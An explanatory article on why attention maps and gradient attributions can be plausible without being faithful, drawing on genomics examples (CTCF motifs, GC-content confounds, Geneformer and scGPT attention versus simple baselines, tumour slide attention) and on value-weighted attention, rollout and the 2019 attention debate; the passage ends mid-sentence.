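# Plausible versus faithful explanations: why attention maps and gradient attributions can mislead about what a model uses

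## What makes an explanation plausible, and what makes it faithful

Suppose a neural network predicts from a stretch of DNA that the protein CTCF binds there. CTCF is a transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and helps control which genes are active. It binds mostly where the DNA contains a particular short pattern, called a motif, which biologists know well. To find out why the network made this prediction, a researcher uses an explanation method that gives each letter of the sequence an importance score. When the scores are plotted along the sequence, the tallest peak is at the CTCF motif.

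That map is a plausible explanation because it would look right to most people who know the biology. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's computation depended on. The map could look the same whether or not the prediction depended on the motif. Much of the trouble with explanation maps comes from people mistaking a plausible map for a faithful one.

### The two definitions

Drawing on earlier authors, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible from faithful explanations of models that process language in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They worried most about readers who cannot tell the difference, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that has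 little to do with how the model reached it.

They also argued that nobody should assess faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. People cannot see the model's computation, and if they understood it they would not need an explanation. They can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how to solve the problem, which measures plausibility. Comparing the explanation with labels that people provided in advance also measures plausibility.

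A map implies that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and researchers can still test this by erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the prediction changes. No map will pass every such test, because an explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method may be faithful enough for one model, task, or region of the possible inputs, but not for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes measuring this degree as an open problem, since researchers can only use indirect measures whose results vary across tasks and models.

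An explanation can be plausible, faithful, both or neither. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran five explanation methods on three DNA models, and their CTCF maps come closest to being both plausible and faithful. In one of the models, the highest-scoring region typically covered more than half of the known binding site, and masking the letters that the better methods ranked highest quickly lowered the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of a plausible explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness, in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar sentences about a model's decisions.

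A faithful explanation can look wrong. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. A map that highlights the snow makes no sense to someone who knows dogs, but it correctly shows what the classifier uses.

The maps that Zhou and colleagues made for two other transcription factors, SP1 and TBP, seem neither plausible nor faithful. They almost never highlighted the true binding site, and masking the letters they did highlight barely changed the prediction. The conclusion about faithfulness is less certain, because if the probability stays high until nearly the whole sequence is masked, the cause may be how the model responds to masked letters rather than a fault in the maps.

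### A plausible map of the wrong thing

A plausible map can fail, as in this example with invented numbers. DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T, and the share of G and C in a stretch is its GC content. A network gives a stretch of DNA a 0.95 probability of binding, and the map peaks on the motif, which occurs only once. A researcher scrambles the motif's letters, which destroys the pattern but leaves the GC content unchanged. The prediction drops to 0.93. She then restores the motif and replaces letters on either side of it, so that the surroundings have a much lower GC content. The prediction drops to 0.40.

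The motif was present and the map highlighted it, but the network relied mostly on something else. The map isn't entirely false, since the motif did account for 0.02.

A network can end up like this because of its training examples, which are sequences that the protein binds and sequences that it does not. If the bound sequences are richer in G and C, the network can separate the two groups fairly well by GC content alone, without relying much on the motif. *kmer-SVM* (2013), which describes a web tool for finding predictive DNA patterns, warns of this problem and matches the unbound sequences to the bound ones in GC content. Zhou and colleagues describe matching theirs for chromosome and length, which leaves GC content free to differ. They chose SP1 and TBP because these proteins favour regions of unusual composition, and they suspect that the background composition confounded the maps.

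A model can depend on sequence composition even when its maps show motifs. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* (2025) describes a model of promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts. One example map showed a strong motif and two weaker ones further up the sequence, but GC content also had a strong effect on the model.

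### Three claims behind one map

Someone who publishes a map with a peak on a motif may mean any of three things, and readers easily take it for all of them:

- The model used this.
- The data contain this pattern: in this collection of sequences, the motif goes together with binding.
- Nature works this way: in a cell, the protein binds because the motif is there.

Checking whether a model used GC content requires a different test from checking whether the data contain a GC pattern. Changing the GC content of an input, as in the invented example, tests whether the model used it. Whether the data contain the pattern depends on how they were assembled. *Genome-wide prediction of topoisomerase IIβ binding by architectural factors and chromatin accessibility* (2021) reports models that predict from sequence where an enzyme that relieves tangles in DNA will bind. Against random background sequences,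 they reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against a background with matching GC content, the same kind of model reached only 0.58 to 0.66. Much of what the models had found was a difference in GC content between the binding sites and the random background.

That difference may not be an artefact, but matching removes it either way. *A widespread role of the motif environment in transcription factor binding* (2015) found that the GC content around a motif helps to predict whether a protein binds there, both in cells and in the test tube. This is an association, and showing cause takes an experiment. The laboratory study *Identification of determinants of differential chromatin accessibility* (2020) compared DNA sequences with and without motifs that should open up the DNA around them, at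 high and low GC content. The motifs opened the DNA at both levels. In embryonic stem cells, though, GC-rich sequences without those motifs were also highly accessible, so GC content seems to matter in its own right there. A model that relies on GC content may therefore have picked up either a flaw in the data set or a fact about cells, and a reader cannot tell which from its map.

A choice within the explanation method can also determine which claim a map supports. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. One version breaks the correlations between inputs, so only the inputs the model uses receive credit. Another keeps the correlations, so credit spreads to related inputs. In a model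 that predicted deaths within five years, this second version gave body mass index a share of the credit even though the researchers had left it out of the model.

That is a defect for someone refused a loan, because only the bank's model matters, but it can help a biologist. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version that keeps correlations recovered more of those 40 genes.

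A model can use an input that has no relation to what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the quantity to predict, X₂ an unrelated disturbance, and X₁ = Y − X₂ a measurement that mixes them. Adding X₁ and X₂ gives Y exactly, so the best linear model weights both equally, although X₂ alone carries no information about Y. Inputs like X₂ are called suppressor variables. In the paper's medical example, a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model needs age to correct the reading. A map that highlights age would pass a removal test, because the predictions get worse without it, but a doctor who concluded from the map that age is associated with the disease would be wrong.

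In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from learning from it, two jobs that are mixed up in these cases. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against what she already knows, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it, which is reasonable only after several rounds of auditing. They argue that even then the analysis yields associations, and any causal conclusion needs further assumptions.

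### What the numbers in a map are

Many DNA, protein and language models are transformers, and Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formulas for how these work. The network represents each position in the sequence as a list of numbers and computes three new lists from it: a query, a key and a value. To find how much position i takes from position j, it multiplies the query of i and the key of j entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the length of the lists. The result is the attention score:

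score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax then turns all the scores of position i into attention weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. An attention map is a picture or table of these weights.

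A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer combines the heads' outputs and passes the result to the next layer. The model's final raw score, before it is turned into a probability, is called the logit. How large an effect looks depends on whether it is measured in logits or in probability. In the invented example, the logit starts at 2.94 and drops to 2.59 when the researcher scrambles the motif, and to −0.41 when she changes the GC content. The second effect is about 27 times the first in probability but only about nine times in logits.

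A gradient attribution is an importance score computed from the derivative of an output, such as a logit, with respect to each input. The derivative measures how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly. The score can miss an input that matters if the function is flat at that point, which is called saturation. Ablation means removing or replacing part of the input or the model and measuring the change in the output.

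Each of these numbers, such as an attention weight of 0.67, is exactly what the network computed. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) splits an explanation into evidence, which is any information that comes out of the model, and interpretation, which is the meaning people give to it. On that view, the question of faithfulness arises when someone interprets the evidence, for example by going from "this weight is large" to "this letter mattered".

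### How much plausibility is worth

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters is entirely faithful but far too complex for a person to understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding an explanation, and understanding as a precondition for using it.

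Colin and colleagues measured usefulness directly, with 1,150 people recruited online, of whom 723 passed the screening. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds. Each image came with the classifier's output and, for most groups, a map from one of six attribution methods. After each round, participants predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without maps. One comparison group never saw a map, and another saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. The utility score compares a group's accuracy with that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

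The results depended on the task. For huskies and wolves, the best method, the gradient-based Grad-CAM, scored 1.34. For leaves from two plant families, the best score was 1.13. For photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, where the classifier was wrong on half of the images, no method beat having no map. The researchers also rated each method with Deletion, a common faithfulness metric that removes the top-ranked pixels step by step and records how far the classifier's score drops. These ratings did not predict which methods helped people. If anything, there was a weak tendency for better-rated methods to help less.

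This evidence covers only one metric and six methods, tested on laypeople choosing between two classes. Faithfulness still matters, because the participants had to predict the classifier's output and a map that misdescribed the classifier would have made their predictions worse. Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed for another reason: a map shows where to look but not what to see there. The highlighted regions of the two foxes looked much alike.

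An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the predictions whose maps looked sensible, even though every map would be false about what the model had used.

Jin and colleagues (2023) argue against using plausibility as a criterion in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI is short for explainable AI). In a review they cite, 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. They agree that plausible explanations help people understand a prediction and make them more willing to accept it, but object that this happens even when the prediction is wrong. They call a plausible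 explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation.

Part of their argument is arithmetic. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 80 per cent, and the doctor accepts the model's answer when the explanation looks good and otherwise uses her own. If explanations look equally good for right and wrong answers, she is in effect accepting answers at random. If she accepts half of them, the pair is right 85 per cent of the time, and however many she accepts, the pair can't do better than 90. The doctor can improve on the model only if its explanations are more plausible when its answers are right.

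Their data come from medical imaging. When 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with a model's help, they rated the maps 6.45 out of 10 on average where their final decision agreed with the model, and 3.82 where it did not. That fits the idea that plausible maps lead doctors to accept a model's predictions, although some of the doctors who agreed may have reached the same answer on their own. In a separate comparison of 16 explanation methods, those with more plausible maps also produced more misleading explanations. This second result is nearly inevitable, because every method explained the same predictions, including the same errors, and a method that makes all maps more plausible also makes the maps of errors more plausible. But it also illustrates their argument that choosing a method for its plausibility means getting more convincing explanations of wrong predictions.

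Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as a means, for example to check whether a method's maps look worse when the model is wrong. They also argue that people can understand an explanation that isn't plausible. Their example is a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A viewer who sees only a patch of colour over the flower has to guess what the classifier relied on. A caption that names the flower makes this clear, even though the flower is a poor reason for the prediction. A DNA map could need a caption too, because high scores scattered over the letters around a motif look like noise without the label "GC content".

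## Checking a map against known biology

Most people who publish a map check whether its high scores match known biology. For a DNA map, they check whether the peaks fall on binding sites that earlier experiments found. For models of cells, where a score often belongs to a pair of genes, they look for the top pairs in a database of genes known to regulate each other. If many of the high scores match, they take this as a sign that the map is right.

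The check is worth doing, but a match is mainly evidence that the data contain the pattern. If the network never saw the database and its scores still match the entries more often than chance would allow, its training data must contain the pattern or something correlated with it. A match can't show that the model used the pattern, because a database of binding sites holds no information about the model. It also adds little to the evidence about nature, since the entry was already in the database.

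A high-scoring site that is missing from the database can still be worth testing. If the map ranks known sites well, such a site is a better candidate for the next experiment than one picked at random. The map doesn't have to be faithful for this, but it should rank sites better than a method that takes much less compute.

### A region on pig chromosome 13

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a typical example of the check in *A Self-Supervised Pre-Trained Transformer Model for Accurate Genomic Prediction of Swine Phenotypes*. They predicted growth traits and piglet mortality from about 50,000 positions where the DNA of pigs differs by a single letter. Their transformer first learned to fill in hidden stretches of these sequences and then to predict the traits. It beat GBLUP, the standard linear method in animal breeding, on all eight traits when tested on the youngest animals, which the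 researchers had kept out of training. It explained 55 per cent of the variation in the most heritable trait, against 46 per cent for GBLUP. The gains for piglet mortality were much smaller, for example 5.4 against 4.2 per cent.

They then looked at the attention weights. For piglet mortality, attention was high in a region of chromosome 13, and earlier studies had linked parts of chromosomes 5 and 13 to the number of stillborn piglets. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the model "is not merely capturing statistical noise" and could suggest new regions to investigate. They also noted that each position in their map covers six of the single-letter differences, so the map can't distinguish between them, and that it would be useful to compare the results with other explanation methods.

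The match could be a coincidence. Pigs have 18 pairs of chromosomes besides the sex chromosomes. If these were all the same length, a region picked at random would land on chromosome 5 or 13 one time in nine. With three high-attention regions, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30 per cent. Xiang and colleagues report that the chromosome matches, but not how close the region is to the earlier findings or how many other regions had high attention. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence even that the data contain a signal at that spot.

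The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, but they support a different claim, that the model gets more information from the DNA than the linear method does. Xiang and colleagues attribute much of this gain to relationships between distant regions, which they see in the attention maps. But the accuracy would be the same if the gain came from something the maps don't show. Testing whether the model relied on the region on chromosome 13 would require removing that region from the input and checking whether the predictions got worse.

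### How genomics papers check their maps

Zhou and colleagues, whose CTCF, SP1 and TBP maps served as examples above, also surveyed how genomics researchers check their explanations. They found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 by searching for abstracts that combined genomics and machine learning with a term such as "interpretability" or "saliency". They then used a language model to extract from each paper which explanation methods it used and how the results were checked.

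In 86 per cent of the papers, the authors used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, meaning someone looked at the maps and judged whether they made sense. Only 2.81 per cent, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to test an explanation. Most presented one to three successful examples, and their authors typically didn't say whether they had looked at other cases or whether any had failed.

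One of the researchers checked the language model's work on 100 papers and agreed with it 98 per cent of the time. The selection of papers is a bigger source of uncertainty. One of the search terms was "attention mechanism", which authors often use to describe their model without using attention to explain anything. Such papers would have no explanation to test in a laboratory, so including them may have lowered the 2.81 per cent figure.

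A few successful examples are very weak evidence that a method works. A method whose maps highlighted the motif in only 5 per cent of 2,000 sequences would still produce 100 good-looking maps from which to choose three for a figure. Zhou and colleagues argue that visual inspection makes this worse, because people notice the maps that fit their expectations and dismiss the others as noise. People also tend to accept a peak that is close to a binding site but not on it. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing a numerical measure before looking at any maps, reporting it for all the sequences, and comparing the result with random scores and with maps of shuffled sequences.

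### Whether a trivial score does as well

A map can easily beat random scores for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. For example, researchers often centre each DNA sequence on the point where the binding signal was strongest, as Zhou and colleagues did, and the motif is usually close to that point. A map that gives the middle letter of every sequence the highest score, with lower scores towards the ends, would therefore find many motifs without using a network. If a real map finds no more motifs than this one, its match with known motifs is not evidence about what the network learned.

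The usual check leaves out this comparison with a trivial score, one that anyone could compute without the model. The simpler way to make the comparison is to test whether the map matches the known biology better than the trivial score does. The other way is to test whether the two combined match it better than the trivial score alone. A map that does worse than the trivial score on its own can still improve the combination if it contains a little information that the trivial score lacks.

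This matters a lot for models of cells, where simple methods are hard to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods for predicting how a cell responds when someone alters a gene's activity. Five of the models were foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). None of the seven did better than the simple methods. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, consider simple methods underexplored for predicting whether a particular gene will respond, and tested several, including a majority vote for each gene.

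### Reading gene regulation off attention

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, made both comparisons for Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on RNA measurements from tens of millions of single cells. The amount of RNA a cell has made from a gene shows how active the gene is. Geneformer's input is a list of a cell's genes, ordered from most to least active, while scGPT's input includes each gene's measured activity. Both models learn by predicting parts of the cell's data that are hidden during training.

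Each position in the input is a gene, so each attention weight belongs to a pair of genes. Kendiukhov pooled the weights in a layer over many cells to get one score for each pair. Researchers hope that a high score means one gene regulates the other, and the developers of both models present finding such pairs as an important use of them.

The attention scores match databases of known biology. In layer 15 of the larger Geneformer model, which has 18 layers numbered from 0, attention ranked pairs from TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and the genes they regulate, above other pairs with an AUROC of 0.750. For STRING, a database of interactions between proteins, the best AUROC was 0.640, in layer 0. Plain correlation, which measures how closely the activity of two genes rises and falls together across cells, reached 0.649 for TRRUST and 0.562 for STRING. From these scores alone, attention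 would appear to capture protein interactions in the early layers and gene regulation in the late ones.

Much of the TRRUST match has a simpler explanation. A few well-studied transcription factors have many listed targets, so a score that is high for those factors will get many pairs right regardless of which genes they regulate. Kendiukhov tested this by shuffling the database while keeping each gene's number of partners the same. In one analysis, attention scored 0.66 against the real database and 0.63 against the shuffled one. After Kendiukhov removed the part of the attention scores that simple gene-activity statistics could predict, the 0.66 dropped to 0.54, not far above guessing.

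A database is also incomplete, so Kendiukhov used an experiment in which other researchers had silenced genes one at a time in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Silencing a gene in this way is called a knockdown. For each of 280 knockdowns, the test divided about 2,000 other genes into those whose activity changed and those whose activity did not. The AUROC here measures how well the other genes' attention scores with the silenced gene rank the genes that changed above the rest.

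Attention reached an AUROC of 0.704, but correlation, a simple calculation on the same cells, scored 0.703. The attention score is therefore weak evidence that Geneformer had learned something about which genes regulate which. The variance of a gene, which measures how much its activity differs from cell to cell, did far better than either, scoring 0.881 on a set of 151 knockdowns where correlation scored 0.696. The gap remained in a supplementary analysis of 269 of the 280 knockdowns, where variance scored 0.887 and the best attention layer scored 0.787.

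Variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene was silenced, so it can't contain any information about which gene regulates which. It probably does well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, while genes with very steady activity rarely change enough to count. Attention's AUROC of 0.704 is therefore not evidence that it captures regulation, since a score that contains no information about regulation can reach 0.881.

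Kendiukhov also tested whether attention contained any useful information that variance lacks. The test used logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several inputs into a probability, on 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and another gene. Using only the other gene's average activity, its variance and how often it went undetected, the formula scored 0.895 on knockdowns it had not been fitted to. Adding attention lowered this score by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. With so many pairs, the test would almost certainly have detected an improvement of 0.005. More flexible formulas and other ways of dividing the data gave similar results.

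Kendiukhov's comparison shows that the match with the knockdowns is no reason to think attention contains regulatory knowledge, but it does not show that Geneformer's attention simply computes variance. Two methods can perform similarly well and work differently. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) compared a transformer they had trained to predict hidden gene activity with a method that looked up similar cells. The lookup method achieved 81 per cent of the transformer's improvement over simple averages but reproduced only 22 per cent of the variation in the transformer's outputs. Kendiukhov removed the heads that match TRRUST to test separately whether the model relies on them.

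Zhang and colleagues also used matched controls to look for trivial explanations of attention scores and other readouts from these models. They found that the readouts can reflect how many RNA molecules the experiment captured per cell, how common a gene is in the data, or how many partners it has in the database. These are trivial scores to try in addition to variance.

### Where attention did better

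Kendiukhov's results were not the same everywhere. In RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, attention clearly beat correlation across more than 1,100 knockdowns. Variance still did better than both, and adding attention to the gene-level features again made almost no difference:

| Score | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
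| Variance alone | 0.881 (151 knockdowns) | 0.866 |
| Average activity, variance and how often undetected, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Kendiukhov concludes that in RPE1 cells, attention predicts the knockdowns better than correlation does because it is a better proxy for the gene-level features, not because it contains more information about regulation.

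The choice of layer also affects the score. In brain cells, Geneformer's attention scored only 0.543 against TRRUST with all layers pooled, but 0.694 in layer 13 alone. In the K562 knockdowns, layer 15 reached 0.743, and its small lead over correlation remained when Kendiukhov chose the layer using some knockdowns and tested it on others. But in an experiment that activated 77 genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation.

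When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes in each pair, 97 per cent of the late-layer association with TRRUST remained, so correlation explains little of it. This result fits poorly with the claim in the paper's title that attention captures co-expression. The supplement states more carefully that attention captures some regulatory structure, but nothing that helps to predict knockdowns once the gene-level features are known. Gene-pair scores reliably ranked the known targets for 7 of 18 transcription factors, but this evidence is weak because 13 of the 18 had only one listed target.

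A failed match is also limited evidence against a map. On one set of brain cells, attention scored 0.524 against the databases, while two algorithms designed to find gene regulation scored 0.523 and 0.526. All three scores are close to chance, so the fault may lie with the databases, which may list regulatory pairs that are active in other tissues. Kendiukhov acknowledges a similar weakness in the knockdown test. No method is known to recover true regulatory pairs on this scale, so nobody can confirm that such a method would score well on the test.

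Other readouts besides attention also show this gap between database matches and experiments. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes using a sparse autoencoder to split the internal activity of Geneformer and scGPT into separate features. Biological databases supplied labels for 29 to 59 per cent of the features, but on a test of whether the features responded specifically to altered genes, the rate was only 6.2 per cent.

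### Tidy maps of brain tumours

With tissue images, researchers can compare a map with measurements from the same kind of tissue instead of a list of known answers. Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues did this for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, in *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026). Their models predict from a microscope slide whether a tumour has a certain genetic change, such as extra copies of the gene EGFR. They cut each slide into small patches, and one of six image networks turned each patch into a list of numbers. A smaller network then gave every patch an attention weight and made its prediction from the weighted sum of these lists. Each weight belongs to a single patch, unlike those in a transformer head, so together the weights form a map of the slide.

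They applied the trained models to 18 tumour samples in which other researchers had measured gene activity at about 69,000 spots. For each sample, they compared the 10% of spots with the highest attention to the 10% with the lowest, using 87 signatures that ranged from single genes to whole pathways, which are groups of genes that work together on a task such as repairing DNA. They measured the differences in Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

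The average difference was 0.329 for pathways and 0.055 for single genes. If the values follow a bell curve, a high-attention spot has a higher pathway score than a low-attention spot about 59 per cent of the time, and a higher single-gene score about 52 per cent of the time. So attention tracks gene programmes loosely. Noise may explain some of the gap between pathways and single genes, because measurements of one gene at one spot are unreliable and averaging over many genes makes them steadier. It is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because the gene sets that mark particular cell types are also averages, and their difference was only 0.068.

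Srikanthan and colleagues also tested whether smoother maps are better, since a map with large, smooth regions looks more convincing than a speckled one. They measured smoothness with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring spots are unrelated and near 1 when they are very similar. The smoothest maps came from ResNet50, a network trained on ordinary photographs, which scored 0.595 against an average of 0.464 for the five networks trained on tissue images. Its maps also had the weakest link to pathways, with a difference of 0.161 against an average of 0.363. CONCH v1.5 had the least smooth maps, at 0.363, and one of the strongest links to pathways, at 0.403. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, and ResNet50 differs from the others in more than smoothness. Still, these results show that smoothness isn't a reliable sign of biological meaning.

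The attention maps also differed between networks. With GigaPath, attention was higher where genes typical of neurons were active (0.355), while with H-Optimus-1 it was lower there (−0.200). The models built on these networks were trained to predict the same genetic changes, and a pathologist could probably give a plausible explanation for either map.

The study does not compare attention with a trivial image score, such as the number of cell nuclei in each patch. The pathways most strongly linked to attention included DNA repair and cell division, which are active where tumour cells are multiplying. Such areas are often crowded with cells, so a nucleus count might pick out many of the same spots. ResNet50 serves as a baseline of sorts, but it is itself a large network. Srikanthan and colleagues accept that attention and gene activity may be linked only because both correlate with the same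 visible features of the tissue. Without a simpler comparison, their result is good evidence that attention tends to fall on active tumour tissue, but not that the networks detect anything more specific in it.

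## Reading an attention map

An attention map takes almost no extra computation to make, because the model computes the weights anyway. Each weight is the share of one position's value that one head, in one layer, copies to another position. The map leaves out how large that value was, where its contents came from and what later layers did with the result, so it can mislead readers who treat it as a record of which inputs the model used.

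The attention weights for a position always add up to 1, even when no position holds anything useful. A large weight therefore means only that its score was higher than the others, and nearly equal scores produce nearly equal weights.

### What the weight multiplies

Suppose an attention head takes in two inputs whose values are single numbers. The first has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and the second has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. They contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the output. The first input appears nine times as strong as the second on the map, but it contributes less than a fifth as much.

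In a transformer each value is a list of numbers, and the head multiplies it by one more matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the result as f(x), so the output of a head at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. They measure the contribution of position j by the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is value-weighted attention.

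They applied it to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22 per cent around its average. That is too little to offset a threefold difference between neighbouring weights, so for most words the weight was a fair guide to how much the head copied.

The exceptions were commas, full stops and the markers that separate passages in BERT's input. These received very large weights, but their value vectors were short. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing the weights on this marker barely affected BERT's predictions. The likely reason is that a head with nothing useful to copy can do almost nothing by putting its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. On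 an attention map, such a token, known as an attention sink, looks like the most important one in the sequence. Many DNA and protein models also have marker tokens at the ends of their inputs, so a bright column there may be a sink too.

A token with little attention weight can also contribute a lot to the output if its value vector is long. A weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports tokens with little weight but very long values. Training may produce long values for inputs that always matter, so that they contribute to the sum whatever weight they get.

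### Where the copied material came from

In the first layer, the value at each position comes from a single letter, word or gene. From the second layer on, each position already combines information from several positions, so a large attention weight on one does not necessarily mean that the input there mattered.

Take three positions, A, B and C. In the first layer, B puts 0.9 of its weight on A and 0.1 on itself, while A and C attend only to themselves. In the second layer, C puts 0.8 on B and 0.2 on itself. A map of the second layer highlights B, but most of what B holds came from A. Following C's weights back through both layers gives A a share of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and B only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

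### A weight has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a map doesn't show whether an input supported the prediction or counted against it. A restaurant review might contain "good service" and "horrible garbage". If the model predicts that the review is negative, both phrases may have high weights, even though removing "good service" would make the model more confident.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They took the part of each input with the highest score, removed it, and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. If the confidence rose instead, the map had presented as support something that counted against the prediction, and they recorded a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the input. They also tested scores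 that multiply each weight by its gradient, meaning the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and versions that use only the gradient's sign or only its size:

| Score | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
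| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result for raw attention mainly to the missing sign. The third row suggests a second cause, because its scores also have no sign but produced fewer violations than the scores with only a sign added. Using the size of the gradient changes which input ranks first, so the input with the highest raw attention probably often hardly mattered. Removing such an input raises or lowers the confidence roughly at random. The 28 to 40 per cent therefore includes these harmless errors as well as inputs that worked against the prediction.

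### Two repairs and what they leave out

Value-weighted attention deals with the first problem and removes most of the false importance of sinks. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in a German-to-English translation model, it matched words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

Value-weighted attention measures length and ignores direction, though. If two inputs contribute 3 and −3, they cancel, but value-weighted attention shows both as important. It is also never negative, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, it and raw attention were among the worst methods for violations. Since it describes one attention layer at a time, it doesn't trace information back to the input.

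Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, addresses the mixing by averaging the heads in each layer and then multiplying the weights from layer to layer, as in the example with A, B and C. It also accounts for the skip connection, which adds the attention layer's output to each position's earlier contents. Rollout gives the two equal weight. In the example, this changes the shares to 0.18 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.60 for C, which puts B ahead of A. Whether the map ranks A or B higher depends on this equal weighting, which rollout assumes rather than measures.

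Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out the size of the value vectors and still can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. Averaging over heads can hide a single head that differs from the rest. Rollout also omits the computations between attention layers, which can amplify or erase what a head has copied.

A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input to the output. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, cites a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, while raw attention weights are not. The proof offers limited reassurance because these Shapley values divide up the flow, not the model's prediction.

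### The dispute of 2019

The debate about attention as an explanation began with simpler models than transformers. Most were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these lists, which the model uses to make its prediction. Attention weights should be easier to interpret here than in a transformer, because there is only one set of them and it is applied right before the output.

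*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) starts from the premise that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention ranked the words in each text with rankings from gradients and from removing each word in turn. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with word removal. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the average tau with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Replacing the BiLSTM with a component that processes each word separately raised agreement with gradients to about 0.65 on both tasks, so the mixing of words before the attention layer probably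 caused much of the disagreement.

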